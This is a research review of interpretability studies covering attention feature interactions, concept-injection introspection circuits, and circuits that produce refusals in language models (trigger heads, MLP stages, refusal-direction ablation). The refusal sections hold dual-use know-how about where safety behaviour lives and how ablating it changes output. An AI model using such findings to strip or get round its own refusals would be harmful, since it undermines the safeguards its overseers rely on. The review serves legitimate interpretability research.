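Counting effects instead of weights avoids this problem. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) did this for Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ablated every regularly active feature in one layer and counted how many features in later layers changed substantially. A few of the ablated features affected far more features than the rest did. Many of these hubs had no biological label, so a search limited to labelled features would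 have missed them. These counts don't show how concentrated connections are in language models.

### Connections that work through attention

TWERA covers only connections within one token position, so, like an attribution graph, it cannot show that a feature changes where a head attends. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by splitting a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

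score = Σ_i Σ_j q_i k_j w_ij + bias and error terms.

Here q_i is the activation of feature i at the token where the head acts, k_j is the activation of feature j at the token the head might attend to, and w_ij depends only on the features' directions and the head's weights. A pair contributes to the score only if both features are active, and it lowers the score if w_ij is negative.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to features that mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed these features from the keys of selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. On multiple-choice questions, some heads use a "correct answer" feature on one of the options to select which letter to retrieve.

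Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses this method to study what happens when a user states a harmful purpose before asking a multiple-choice question. On 129 two-option questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku was right every time without the statement and 48.1% of the time with it. The second figure is about chance, so the model wasn't consistently choosing the wrong answer.

The model still seemed to distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, because the "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. But the heads that normally retrieve the answer no longer reliably attended to that option. The main cause was a refusal feature on the query side, which is usually active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. It lowers the attention score by interacting with harm-detecting features on the key side. In one of these heads, the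 interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

Suppose the "correct answer" feature adds 3 to the score of the right option, and the wrong option scores 0. If the head attends only to these two, it gives the right option e³/(e³ + 1), or 95%, of its attention. Now suppose the refusal feature becomes active and a harm feature is active only on the right option. If this pair contributes −3.5, the right option's score falls to −0.5 and its share of attention to 38%. The head now attends more to the wrong option, even though the "correct answer" feature is as active as before.

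Inhibiting the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Inhibiting it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same result, which is strong evidence that its effect passes through attention. When active, the feature blocks retrieval of the right answer, though not every time. Lists of downstream features would not show the connection between the refusal and harm features, because the two act at different tokens and neither has to activate the other.

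The evidence for the harm features is weaker. Inhibiting the harm feature on the right option did not consistently restore the right answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that harm detection may be spread over more features and layers than the refusal signal. The refusal feature also interacts with parts of the activations that the learned features don't capture.

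## Reporting an injected concept: many weak signals and a few gates

A feature can also be a hub because many other features feed into it. The largest example comes from experiments in which researchers add a vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's residual stream and ask the model whether it detects an injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, in which hundreds of thousands of features converge on a small set of gates. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports gates made of attention heads in three other models, and these seem at first to work the opposite way.

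### Injecting a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the experiment. To make a vector for bread, Macar and colleagues record the residual stream at the last token of "Tell me about bread" and subtract its average over 100 unrelated words. They multiply the result by a strength α and add it to the stream at one layer. They tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials, then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.

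Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. They reported an injected thought before writing anything about the concept, so they could not have inferred it from their own text. Lindsey counts a report as introspective awareness only if it is accurate and depends causally, by an internal route, on the state it describes. The report must also come from an internal representation of that state, and not just translate the state into words. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition and warns that the mechanism may be shallow and narrow.

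Naming the concept could be such a translation, since a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely. Answering "Yes" needs another explanation, because nothing in the vector refers to an injection. Macar and colleagues therefore focus on detection. When they added vectors at layer 37 with α = 4, Gemma reported an injected thought on 38% of trials, averaged over 500 concepts, and on none of the control trials. A second language model judged the replies. The detection rate was 100% for garlic and 97% for trees, but 0% for silk, mirrors and irony.

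In control trials, where no concept is injected, the model makes no false reports when the prompts are numbered "Trial 1" to "Trial 10". Some other numbers do produce false reports. For example, "Trial 30" reliably makes the model report a thought about apples.

### Gates that promote "No"

To find the layers that matter, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of each later MLP with its average from runs without an injection. Layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. They then looked inside the MLPs with Gemma Scope 2, a public set of transcoders, and calculated how strongly each feature pushes the answer towards "Yes" or "No":

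push = activation × (direction the feature writes · (u_Yes − u_No)).

The directions u_Yes and u_No raise the logits of "Yes" and "No". Direct logit attribution uses them to measure how much each feature promotes "Yes" over "No" at the last token of the prompt. The 200 features with the most negative values, which promote "No" most strongly, became the candidate gates.

The top candidate is feature 9959 in layer 45 (L45 F9959). In ordinary text it responds to tokens just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". In the experiment it is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as the researchers add or subtract a stronger vector, so a plot of activity against strength looks like an upside-down V. When active, a gate of this kind blocks the report, whereas the gate in Gao and Gao's sentence-labelling circuit opens a later stage.

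Macar and colleagues "ablate" a gate by restoring it to the value it has without an injection, not by setting it to zero. If an injection reduces a gate's activity from 5,000 to 2,000, ablating the gate adds 3,000 times its write direction to the MLP's output. Ablating the top-ranked gates this way lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting them to zero should have the opposite effect, because it would remove their support for "No".

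Copying the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one raised detection to at most 25.1%. The gates therefore account for a large part of the effect but not all of it. The 200 features that most promote "Yes" had no clear effect in either test, so the injection seems to work mainly by weakening a default "No".

### Hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers

A single feature can't easily produce the upside-down V. A transcoder feature takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a threshold, so if adding a vector lowers its activity, subtracting the vector should raise it. Intermediate features can solve this. Suppose one feature responds when the vector is added and another when it is subtracted, and each lowers the gate by twice its own activity:

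gate = max(0, 10 − 2 × max(0, α) − 2 × max(0, −α)).

The gate's activity is 10 at α = 0 and 2 at both α = 4 and α = −4. To detect many concepts this way, a model would need many intermediate features that respond to different directions.

Macar and colleagues searched for such features, which they call evidence carriers, using four criteria:

1. The feature's activity rises with the strength of the injection.
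2. Its activity correlates with whether the model detects the concept.
3. Its activity correlates with whether the model can name the concept.
4. The direction it writes has a negative match with the direction that the top gates read, so it should lower their activity.

They identified about 441,000 carriers among the roughly 6.3 million features in layers 38 to 61. Some carriers, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to granite, relate to the injected concept. Others respond to many concepts and are associated with interjections or informal transitions in ordinary text. The strongest 100,000 carriers are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection, while the gates are concentrated in layers 45 to 61.

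Small sets of carriers have little effect on behaviour. Detection fell only gradually as the researchers restored more carriers to their uninjected values, and reached 13.8% when they restored all 441,000. Copying all the carriers' injected values into runs without an injection raised detection to only about 10.5%. A set of fewer than 200 gates had a larger effect in both directions.

The carriers affect the gates more clearly. In tests with six concepts, the activity of L45 F9959 was about 1,700 to 2,300 under injection. Restoring all its upstream carriers roughly doubled this, to between 3,800 and 5,950. The strongest 5% of carriers alone produced a substantial rise, while features with weak estimated connections to the gate made almost no difference. Two other gates behaved similarly. L45 F9959 thus receives input from many features, and no small group of them controls it.

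### What the selection guarantees

Both stages consist of features that the researchers chose for particular properties. An experiment that only confirms one of those properties adds little evidence.

| | Gates | Evidence carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen because | they promote "No" | they respond to the injection and write against the gates |
| Found afterwards | injection in either direction suppresses them | they are most common just after the injection |
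| Effect of restoring uninjected values | detection falls to 10.1% | detection falls to 13.8% and gate activity rises |

The gates promote "No" by definition, so making them more active is bound to favour that answer. The real evidence for the gates is that an injection suppresses them strongly enough to change the answer so often, because the way they were selected did not guarantee either the suppression or its strength.

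The evidence for the carriers is weaker. To test L45 F9959, Macar and colleagues selected the upstream features whose removal most increases its activity, so some increase was inevitable. The size of the increase and the contrast with weakly connected features are more informative. The fourth criterion is also easy to meet, since two unrelated directions have a negative match about half the time. Many of the 441,000 features may therefore have only interference weights to the gates and play no part in the mechanism.

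The carriers' effect on detection is open to a similar doubt. They make up about 7% of the features in these layers and were chosen partly because they respond to the injection. Resetting all of them removes much of the injection's trace from the MLPs, so detection might fall even if the carriers never acted through the gates. A mediation test that resets the carriers while holding the gates at their injected values could settle this. The main experiments instead measure the link from carriers to gates and the link from gates to the answer separately.

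Attribution graphs provide partly independent support, because their method doesn't choose features for promoting "No". Macar and colleagues calculate a feature's importance as

(1/ΔL) ∫ (∂L/∂A)(∂A/∂s) ds,

where A is the feature's activity, s is the injection strength, L is the score for the answer, and ΔL is the total change in that score. The integral runs from zero to full strength, so it is less likely than a single gradient to miss a threshold. In the graph for bread, food features and more general features feed into carriers in the middle layers, and these converge on L45 F9959 as the most important gate.

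### Detecting a concept and naming it

Macar and colleagues tested naming separately from detection by starting the model's reply with a sentence that claims to detect a thought, so the model only had to supply the concept. Detection worked best when they injected the vector in the middle layers, while naming kept improving as they moved the injection towards the late layers.

The gates mostly affect detection. Restoring them cut detection by about three quarters but lowered naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. With the gates active again, the model's replies would usually deny noticing anything, but the model could often still name the concept when the reply presupposed one. Restoring the carriers lowered naming further, to 38.3%, which is expected if many of them represent the concept itself. The two abilities therefore share some early components but differ in later ones.

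### How training changes the gates

The base version of Gemma, which has not been trained as an assistant, claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. L45 F9959 still has an upside-down V in this model, though a much weaker one, even though *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes the circuit as absent from the base model in its abstract. The researchers analyzed both models with transcoders trained on the assistant version, so part of the difference may come from the transcoders fitting the base model less well.

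Results from OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, suggest that the ability appears when the model is trained to prefer better replies over worse ones. Before this stage, when the model had been trained on example replies, it reported detecting a thought more often without an injection than with one. After this stage, the detection rate exceeded the false-report rate by 9.8 percentage points. The researchers did not trace how this training produces gates.

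Removing the direction that mediates refusals in Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, and raised false reports from 0% to 7.3%. The gates kept their upside-down V pattern, so they are probably separate from any gate that controls refusals.

The model can also report a concept without depending on these gates. Macar and colleagues trained a fixed vector that raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false reports. With this vector, L45 F9959 was already suppressed, and features in the last layers contributed more to the answer. The vector seems to make the model more assertive in general. It also made the model worse at recognising text that someone else had inserted into its replies, lowering the detection rate from 36.3% to 16.1%.

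### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues wanted a task that needs neither transcoders nor a judge. Their prompt lists ten labelled tokens. They add a concept vector at one of these tokens or at none, and the model has to give that token's label or answer "none". They take as its answer whichever of the eleven permitted options has the highest logit at the first output position.

Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, Qwen3-4B located the injection on 54% of trials, LLaMA-3.1-8B on 44% and Gemma-3-12B on 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. LLaMA also named a position on 37% of trials without an injection. The choice of concepts favoured the models, because the researchers kept only the 300 that the models had located best in earlier tests. The final results come from a separate part of that set.

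To find the components that control whether the model reports a position, Zou and colleagues trained two masks, each of which selects 32 attention heads from the middle layers. The first selects heads whose outputs from an injected run make the model report a position when copied into an uninjected run. The second selects heads whose outputs from an uninjected run make the model answer "none" when copied into an injected run. The two sets share 16 to 18 heads, depending on the model, and the researchers call both sets gate heads. The percentages below come from new concepts and tokens.

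| Run and outcome | Qwen | LLaMA | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection: reports a position | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| The same, with injected gate-head outputs | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Injection: answers "none" | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| The same, with uninjected gate-head outputs | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |

The selection guaranteed that the heads would have these effects only on the training data. The researchers chose the heads using ordered digits as labels, but the same heads also worked with letters, number words and shuffled labels. On validation data, random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects.

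Patching heads one at a time revealed one or two heads in a later layer that affect which position the model reports. These router heads attend from the end of the prompt to the token just after the injected one. When the researchers forced them to attend to the token after a different candidate, Qwen reported that candidate on 63% of trials, LLaMA on 70% and Gemma on 36%. Gemma still reported the real injection site on 28%.

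### Crossed patching

The next experiment tests the two groups of heads together by making their outputs conflict. Zou and colleagues start with a run that has no injection. They copy in the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position, say 3, and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, say 7. If the gate heads determine whether the model reports a position and the router heads determine which one, the model should answer 7.

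| Position reported | Qwen | LLaMA | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the gate-head outputs | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Source of the router-head outputs | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Each other position, on average | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

The rest of the answers were "none". This test predicts a specific new answer, like the swap from Texas to California in the Dallas circuit. The result was less clear in some settings. With shuffled number words, LLaMA named the router heads' position on only 20.7% of trials and one of the eight unrelated positions on about two thirds.

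The test doesn't show whether the gate heads also carry information about position. The gate heads come before the router heads and could pass them this information, but the experiment overwrites the router heads' outputs, which would erase it. Zou and colleagues also trained the mask for this test with the router heads already attending to the right place, which favours heads that affect only whether the model reports something.

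Other combinations show how much each group affects the decision to report. When the gate heads in an injected run were given outputs from an uninjected run, the models answered "none" on 54% to 76% of trials, even when the router heads had outputs from an injected run. In uninjected runs, giving only the router heads injected outputs changed the rate of position reports by less than six percentage points, while giving only the gate heads injected outputs raised it by 26 to 31 points. The two groups' roles are not fully separate, because giving the router heads uninjected outputs in an injected run also made "none" more common.

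### Do the two accounts conflict?

Zou's gate heads promote a report, while Macar's gate features block one. In both studies, however, restoring the gates to their uninjected state suppresses reports, and setting them to their injected state produces reports.

The difference in sign comes partly from the units being compared. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction and its activity can't fall below zero, so an active gate can be described as supporting "No". An attention head has no comparable off state because it writes some vector in every run. Its injected output could favour a report by adding support for a position or by removing support for "none", and Zou and colleagues' patches don't distinguish between the two.

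The tasks also differ in how much they rely on attention. In Zou's task, the vector is at an earlier token, so attention heads must carry information about it to the end of the prompt. In Macar's experiments, many carriers at the final token respond in the layer right after the injection, so attention is needed less.

Macar and colleagues found that ablating any one attention layer had little effect, but this doesn't rule out a group like Zou and colleagues' 32 heads, which are spread over four to eight layers. Gao and Gao's opposing heads in Llama, for example, mattered as a group although no single head did. Zou and colleagues did not study MLPs.

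The two accounts could therefore describe parts of one process, in which attention heads bring evidence of an injection to the final token and MLP features there use it to control whether the model gives the default answer or reports the injection. Testing this would require finding both kinds of gate in the same model. One could then restore the gate heads to their uninjected state and check whether features such as L45 F9959 become active again.

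### A general shift towards "Yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a vector at a sentence and asked the model whether it detected a thought there. In the most favourable setting, the injection raised the logit of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 on this question, and by 3.22 on unrelated questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

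Macar and colleagues give several arguments that detection in Gemma does not depend on just one direction that promotes "Yes". In one experiment, they found the direction that best separates the average vectors of concepts with high and low detection rates, then swapped the vectors' components along it between the two groups. If detection depended on that direction alone, the swap should also exchange the groups' detection rates. The swap lowered detection of the easily detected concepts from 66% to 39%, but swapping everything except that direction lowered it almost as much, to 44%.

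The researchers also subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference in both directions. If a single direction controlled the "Yes" answer, at most one of the two injections should trigger a report. Both triggered reports for 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

These results are evidence against a single "Yes" direction, but an injection could still make the model less likely to answer "No" to any question. The top gates respond to "no" in many ordinary contexts, so suppressing them might have this general effect even though many directions contribute to the suppression. The most direct check would be to inject the same vectors while asking Gemma unrelated questions, and measure both the answers and the activation of L45 F9959. Hahami and colleagues note that Lindsey did use control questions with the Claude models.

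Tasks that ask where an injection occurred avoid most of this problem, because a shift towards "Yes" wouldn't help a model name the right place. Llama 3.1 8B, which failed the control for yes-or-no questions, identified which of ten sentences contained the injection with up to 88% accuracy. Hahami and colleagues propose that attention heads carry the disturbance to the end of the prompt and later layers turn it into an answer. Localization worked only for injections in early layers, where Zou and colleagues also injected their vectors. In Zou's task, a general push away from "none" could explain some of the gate heads' effect, but not which position the model chose.

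### Detecting an injection or any anomaly

The model might also be detecting that something is unusual, without distinguishing a change to its activations from a strange prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these trials as injections. Even when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, they could not reliably tell the two apart. Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues traced their circuit, also failed this test.

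Singh and colleagues argue that strong introspection requires one internal state to represent another, and that a simple alarm for unusual activity could produce the same reports. The circuit in Gemma looks much like such an alarm, and Macar and colleagues describe it as anomaly detection. They show that detection takes several steps, but not that any feature represents an injection having occurred. Recording the gates' activations while the model reads a prompt about an obsession would show whether strange text suppresses them as an injection does.

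Zou and colleagues argue that their models do more than respond to any large disturbance. When they replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, the models named a position no more often than they did without an injection. The models also rarely pointed to a concept's name when it replaced a listed word and nothing was injected. But the researchers compared the random vectors with concepts chosen because the models located them well. When they injected concepts from the bottom of their ranking, Qwen located only 1.7% of them, close to the 0.8% for random vectors. The mechanism is therefore selective about direction, but so is a detector that responds to only some kinds of unusual activity.

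## Refusal: an early trigger or a distributed decision

A model that reports an injected concept departs from its default answer because it detected something in its own activations. Refusal depends on detecting something in the prompt, but detection alone doesn't determine the response. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes four models in which a simple probe identified politically sensitive questions about China with 94% to 99% accuracy, even on topics left out of the probe's training. The models' replies still differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda in 94% of cases, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88% and refused in 12%. Some later part of each model must turn the detected content into a particular response.

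### A proposed trigger in Qwen3-8B

Frank looked for that part in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and 1,152 attention heads. The main tests use 120 pairs of questions, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?". The proposed circuit has three steps:

1. A signal that the content is sensitive forms in layers 15 and 16.
2. Head 17.17 attends to the sensitive word and writes a signal for later layers. On the control questions, it attends to punctuation instead. Frank calls this head a gate, and its activity should open the next step.
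3. Amplifier heads in layers 22 and 23 strengthen the signal towards refusal. They attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, so they seem to use what earlier layers wrote and not the sensitive word itself.

Frank searched for these heads with three methods. Direct logit attribution measures how much each head pushes the output towards refusal words and away from the first meaningful word of the control answer. Directional intervention changes only the part of a head's activation that lies along the direction for sensitive content. It subtracts five times that part, which reverses it at four times its original strength. Activation swapping replaces the head's whole activation with its activation on the paired question.

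The last two methods use the same score. Frank records the model's reply to the control question, then measures how much less probability the model assigns to that reply after the sensitive question. An intervention matters if it changes this difference.

| Method | Rank of head 17.17 | Top-ranked head |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 149th on 24 pairs, 292nd on 120 pairs | 35.25 (24 pairs) |
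| Directional intervention | 6th (1.8% of the gap) | 22.7 (8.8% of the gap) |
| Activation swapping | 1st of the 10 heads tested | 17.17 |

### Why direct attribution can miss a trigger

A trigger can affect refusal by writing along directions that later heads read, and direct attribution leaves out these indirect effects. Suppose a trigger adds 0.01 to the refusal score directly and causes three later heads to add 0.5 each. Direct attribution assigns 0.01 to the trigger and 1.5 to the later heads, but removing the trigger lowers the score by 1.51, assuming nothing compensates.

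The same mismatch appears on other tasks. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) describes late heads in a Gemma model that write nothing directly towards the sign of an arithmetic answer but still affect it through later MLPs. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) ranks heads by direct writing and by activation patching, on questions whose answers the model must infer from a sentence hidden in a long text. The top ten heads from the two rankings have only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

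Direct attribution can still find an important group of components. When Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads in Qwen3-8B that ranked highest by direct writing, the model's score fell from 0.401 to zero, while ablating random heads left it near its original value. The ranking within a group is less reliable and tends to favour late layers. In a model studied in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), components in the later half received about twice as much direct credit as those in the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

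The methods also give different results for refusal in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised MLPs. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) used direct attribution and found almost no contribution from attention. A gradient-based estimate, which includes indirect effects, showed attention in layer 40 opposing refusal about as strongly as the MLPs in layer 47 promoted it. Gradients can overstate an effect, but an intervention supports a similar finding in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. Halving the output of attention in the last layer made the model refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered.

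### How much depends on head 17.17

A trigger can therefore rank low in direct attribution without contradicting Frank's account. But if the later steps depend on the trigger, its total effect, which activation swapping measures, should be large.

Inserting head 17.17's activation from the control run into the run on the sensitive question closed 1.13% of the gap between the two runs in the control reply's log-probability. Frank calls this percentage the head's necessity. The reverse swap reproduced 0.34% of the gap, which is the head's sufficiency. If the gap were 2 nats per token, these effects would be about 0.023 and 0.007 nats per token. They are unlikely to be chance, since none of 10,000 random sign flips of the data gave as strong a combined result.

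The two numbers are more consistent with a head that makes a small contribution to a sum than with one that acts as a switch. A head in an OR gate should have high sufficiency, and a head in an AND gate should have high necessity.

But the score makes both numbers hard to interpret. The control reply in the example is about the Berlin Wall, so a head that only carried the question's topic could also change that reply's probability. Swapping activations between two harmless questions on different topics would show how much of the effect comes from the topic.

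Few of the sensitive questions produced refusals. Automated labeling marked nine of the 120 replies as refusals, eight of them about Tiananmen, while two human raters counted 22 and 44. The head could have a larger effect on the questions the model refuses, but the average would hide this.

Ranking first among ten heads is also a limited result, because Frank chose the ten by directional intervention and did not swap the other 1,142. A late head can score high on both necessity and sufficiency, so those scores don't establish the order in which the heads act. The evidence for that order comes from the layer numbers and a knockout test.

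In that test, Frank set the output of head 17.17 to zero and measured the direct contributions of six later heads. Five contributions fell, but that of head 22.6 rose, offsetting almost a third of the combined fall. In a smaller test on 20 pairs, knocking out 17.17 reduced later contributions by 10.5% on average. Knocking out random heads at similar depths reduced them by 3.9% on average, and no single random head reduced them by more than 7.7%. The later heads thus depend partly on 17.17, and more than they do on a typical head.

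None of this establishes that the amplifiers pass the trigger's effect on to the answer. Testing this would require swapping the activation of 17.17 while holding the amplifiers fixed. The amplifiers Frank tested each contribute less than 1% of the direct attribution, so other components must write most of the final signal. MLPs supply about 23% of it on the 120 pairs and about 61% on prompts that concentrate on one topic.

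### Other models and actual refusals

Frank found candidates for the same role in two smaller models, where they ranked first by both directional intervention and swapping.

| Model | Proposed trigger | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13.7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

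The effects are larger than in Qwen, though still small. In Phi, knocking out the trigger increased the contribution of 16.13, which Frank calls the top amplifier. Nine other models had candidate heads, but Frank did not run the knockout test on them.

Changing the proposed trigger alone had little effect on what the models wrote. Human raters judged all 33 of the unmodified Phi replies to harmful requests to be refusals, and 32 of 33 after an intervention on head 13.7. Intervening on five heads in layer 13 or seven in layer 16 left 30 refusals in each case, while intervening on ten heads across several layers left 8. In Gemma, a multi-head intervention reduced the count only from 30 to 29 out of 30. At least in Phi, refusal seems to depend on many heads acting together, as the weak readers do in Gao and Gao's labelling circuit.

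### Many writers

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the write along the refusal direction is spread across many components. This is the direction in layer 16 that separates refused requests from answered ones, measured at the last token before the model's reply. The paper scores each head by how specifically it writes along this direction. The top ten heads account for 45% of the total score, and 67 heads are needed to reach 80%. The top head, 16.23, accounts for 11.7%. MLPs contribute 38% of the write.

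This finding is compatible with Frank's single trigger because Reblitz-Richardson measured which heads write the refusal signal, while Frank looked for a head that affects other writers. Frank's direct attribution in Qwen is also spread over many components. A trigger in OLMo could score as poorly on Reblitz-Richardson's measure as head 17.17 does on direct attribution. Finding one would require knocking out earlier heads and checking whether the 67 writers weaken.

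Reblitz-Richardson used patching to test what affects the refusal signal in OLMo. Swapping activations between similar harmful and harmless requests changed the signal. Restricting the swap to a single direction for harm kept about a third of this effect, while restricting it to three random directions kept almost none. Detected harm therefore contributes to refusal in OLMo, but most of the effect comes from other differences between the requests.

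The components that write the refusal direction may be in different layers in different models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examined the direction shared by refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge. The heads most aligned with it were in the last fifth of the layers in a Llama and a Qwen model, but spread over much of the first 60% in a Gemma model. The paper used the same measure for all three models, so the difference is less likely to come from the method.

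### Amplifier heads or MLPs

A more serious conflict concerns what comes after the trigger. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, studied six models and also propose three stages, but with MLP neurons in the middle. Detection heads respond to harmful words, "safety neurons" carry and strengthen the signal, and refusal heads help write the reply. Removing the detection heads weakened the refusal heads' contribution, and removing the neurons weakened it more. These results support the claim that the last stage depends on both earlier ones, but they don't show which of the two matters more, because Chu and colleagues removed different proportions of heads and neurons.

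Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, tested this kind of route in Qwen3-8B, the model in which Frank located the amplifiers. They exchanged the attention outputs of layers 16 to 19 between paired harmful and harmless requests, at the position just before the reply. This changed the score for refusal words relative to compliance words. They then kept the exchange but restored the original outputs of either the MLPs or the attention in layers 20 to 23.

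Restoring the MLPs removed 79.4% of the shift. Restoring attention made the shift 34.6% larger, so attention in these layers on balance counteracted the change. The exchanged layers include Frank's trigger, and the restored layers include all six later heads from the knockout test. If those heads were the main route from the trigger to refusal, restoring attention should have reduced the shift.

The two studies still differ in important ways. Weng and colleagues used harmful requests instead of political questions and changed only one token position, whereas Frank swapped activations at every prompt token. Amplifiers could also exist alongside stronger opposing heads in the same layers. But for harmful requests, at least, the result suggests that the next stage in Qwen3-8B is MLPs rather than attention heads. Those four layers may not be the only route, since in a related test, restoring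 three MLPs chosen at random from later layers removed about 30% of the shift.

In a test on 100 harmless requests, inserting attention outputs from harmful ones also raised refusals from 11 to 39, and restoring selected later MLPs lowered them to 14. This is stronger behavioural evidence for a link between stages than Frank has for 17.17, but the test exchanged whole layers of attention, so it doesn't identify any one head as a trigger.

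### One pass or many generated tokens

Frank, Reblitz-Richardson, and Weng and colleagues all measure the refusal signal just before the reply begins. Chu and colleagues instead identified their refusal heads and safety neurons from activity averaged over the reply. Kompella and Mahajan argue that in Sarvam-30B, the decision itself develops over the tokens it generates. The model detects harm most clearly around the middle of its 19 layers, but the change that accompanies refusal grows towards the final layers and is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer.

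In a single forward pass, adding the harm direction at layer 10 raised the log-probability of a refusal word, as decoded at that layer, by 1.70 nats. The gain shrank to 0.62 nats at layer 14, and by the last layer the word was less probable than it was without the added direction. When Kompella and Mahajan added the same direction at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered. With a random direction of the same length, it refused about 13%.

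The contrast is weaker than it looks, because repeated additions are a larger intervention and the two tests have different outcomes. In the single-pass test, the refusal word also had a log-probability of about −38 nats without any intervention, so the model was far from refusing at that point. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a refusal word would be out of place before the reasoning ends.

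Weng and colleagues tracked this timing in six Qwen models that can reason before answering. Harm remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs added little to the refusal signal until the answer began, when their contribution rose sharply. Their contribution at the start of the answer was nearly as strong with reasoning turned off. These models therefore don't need to generate many tokens before producing a strong refusal signal, although reasoning may still affect the decision when it is present.

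Kompella and Mahajan make their claim only for Sarvam-30B and did not test it in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answers without a reasoning trace. Frank's evidence for 17.17 comes from swaps on the prompt, so we can infer little from it about how a written chain of reasoning affects refusal. One could compare the accounts by changing the harm signal only during Sarvam's reasoning and measuring the refusal score at the first word of its answer.

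## Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Two studies can find different refusal circuits in the same model because the model has two mechanisms, or because the studies used different prompts and methods. Makou and colleagues examined this problem in a simpler setting. Using a single task, they varied only how common the words in the prompt were and extracted a new circuit each time.

The task is to copy a word from an earlier sequence. For example, "lamp river stone cloud paper lamp river" should continue with "stone". The real prompts had five random words, a target, ten more words, and then the first five again. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data of the Pythia models, and matched word length across the bands. A fifth condition, the control, drew from all four bands in proportion to frequency. The researchers extracted three circuits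 per condition from each of five models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

They used ACDC, an algorithm that tests the edges between components one at a time. It replaces each edge's value with the one from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If the output barely changes, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

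### Different edges, similar accuracy

The table gives the overlap between two circuits, which is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. It also gives each circuit's average accuracy on its own condition and on the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
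| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Someone with only one circuit per band could easily conclude that rare words need extra components.

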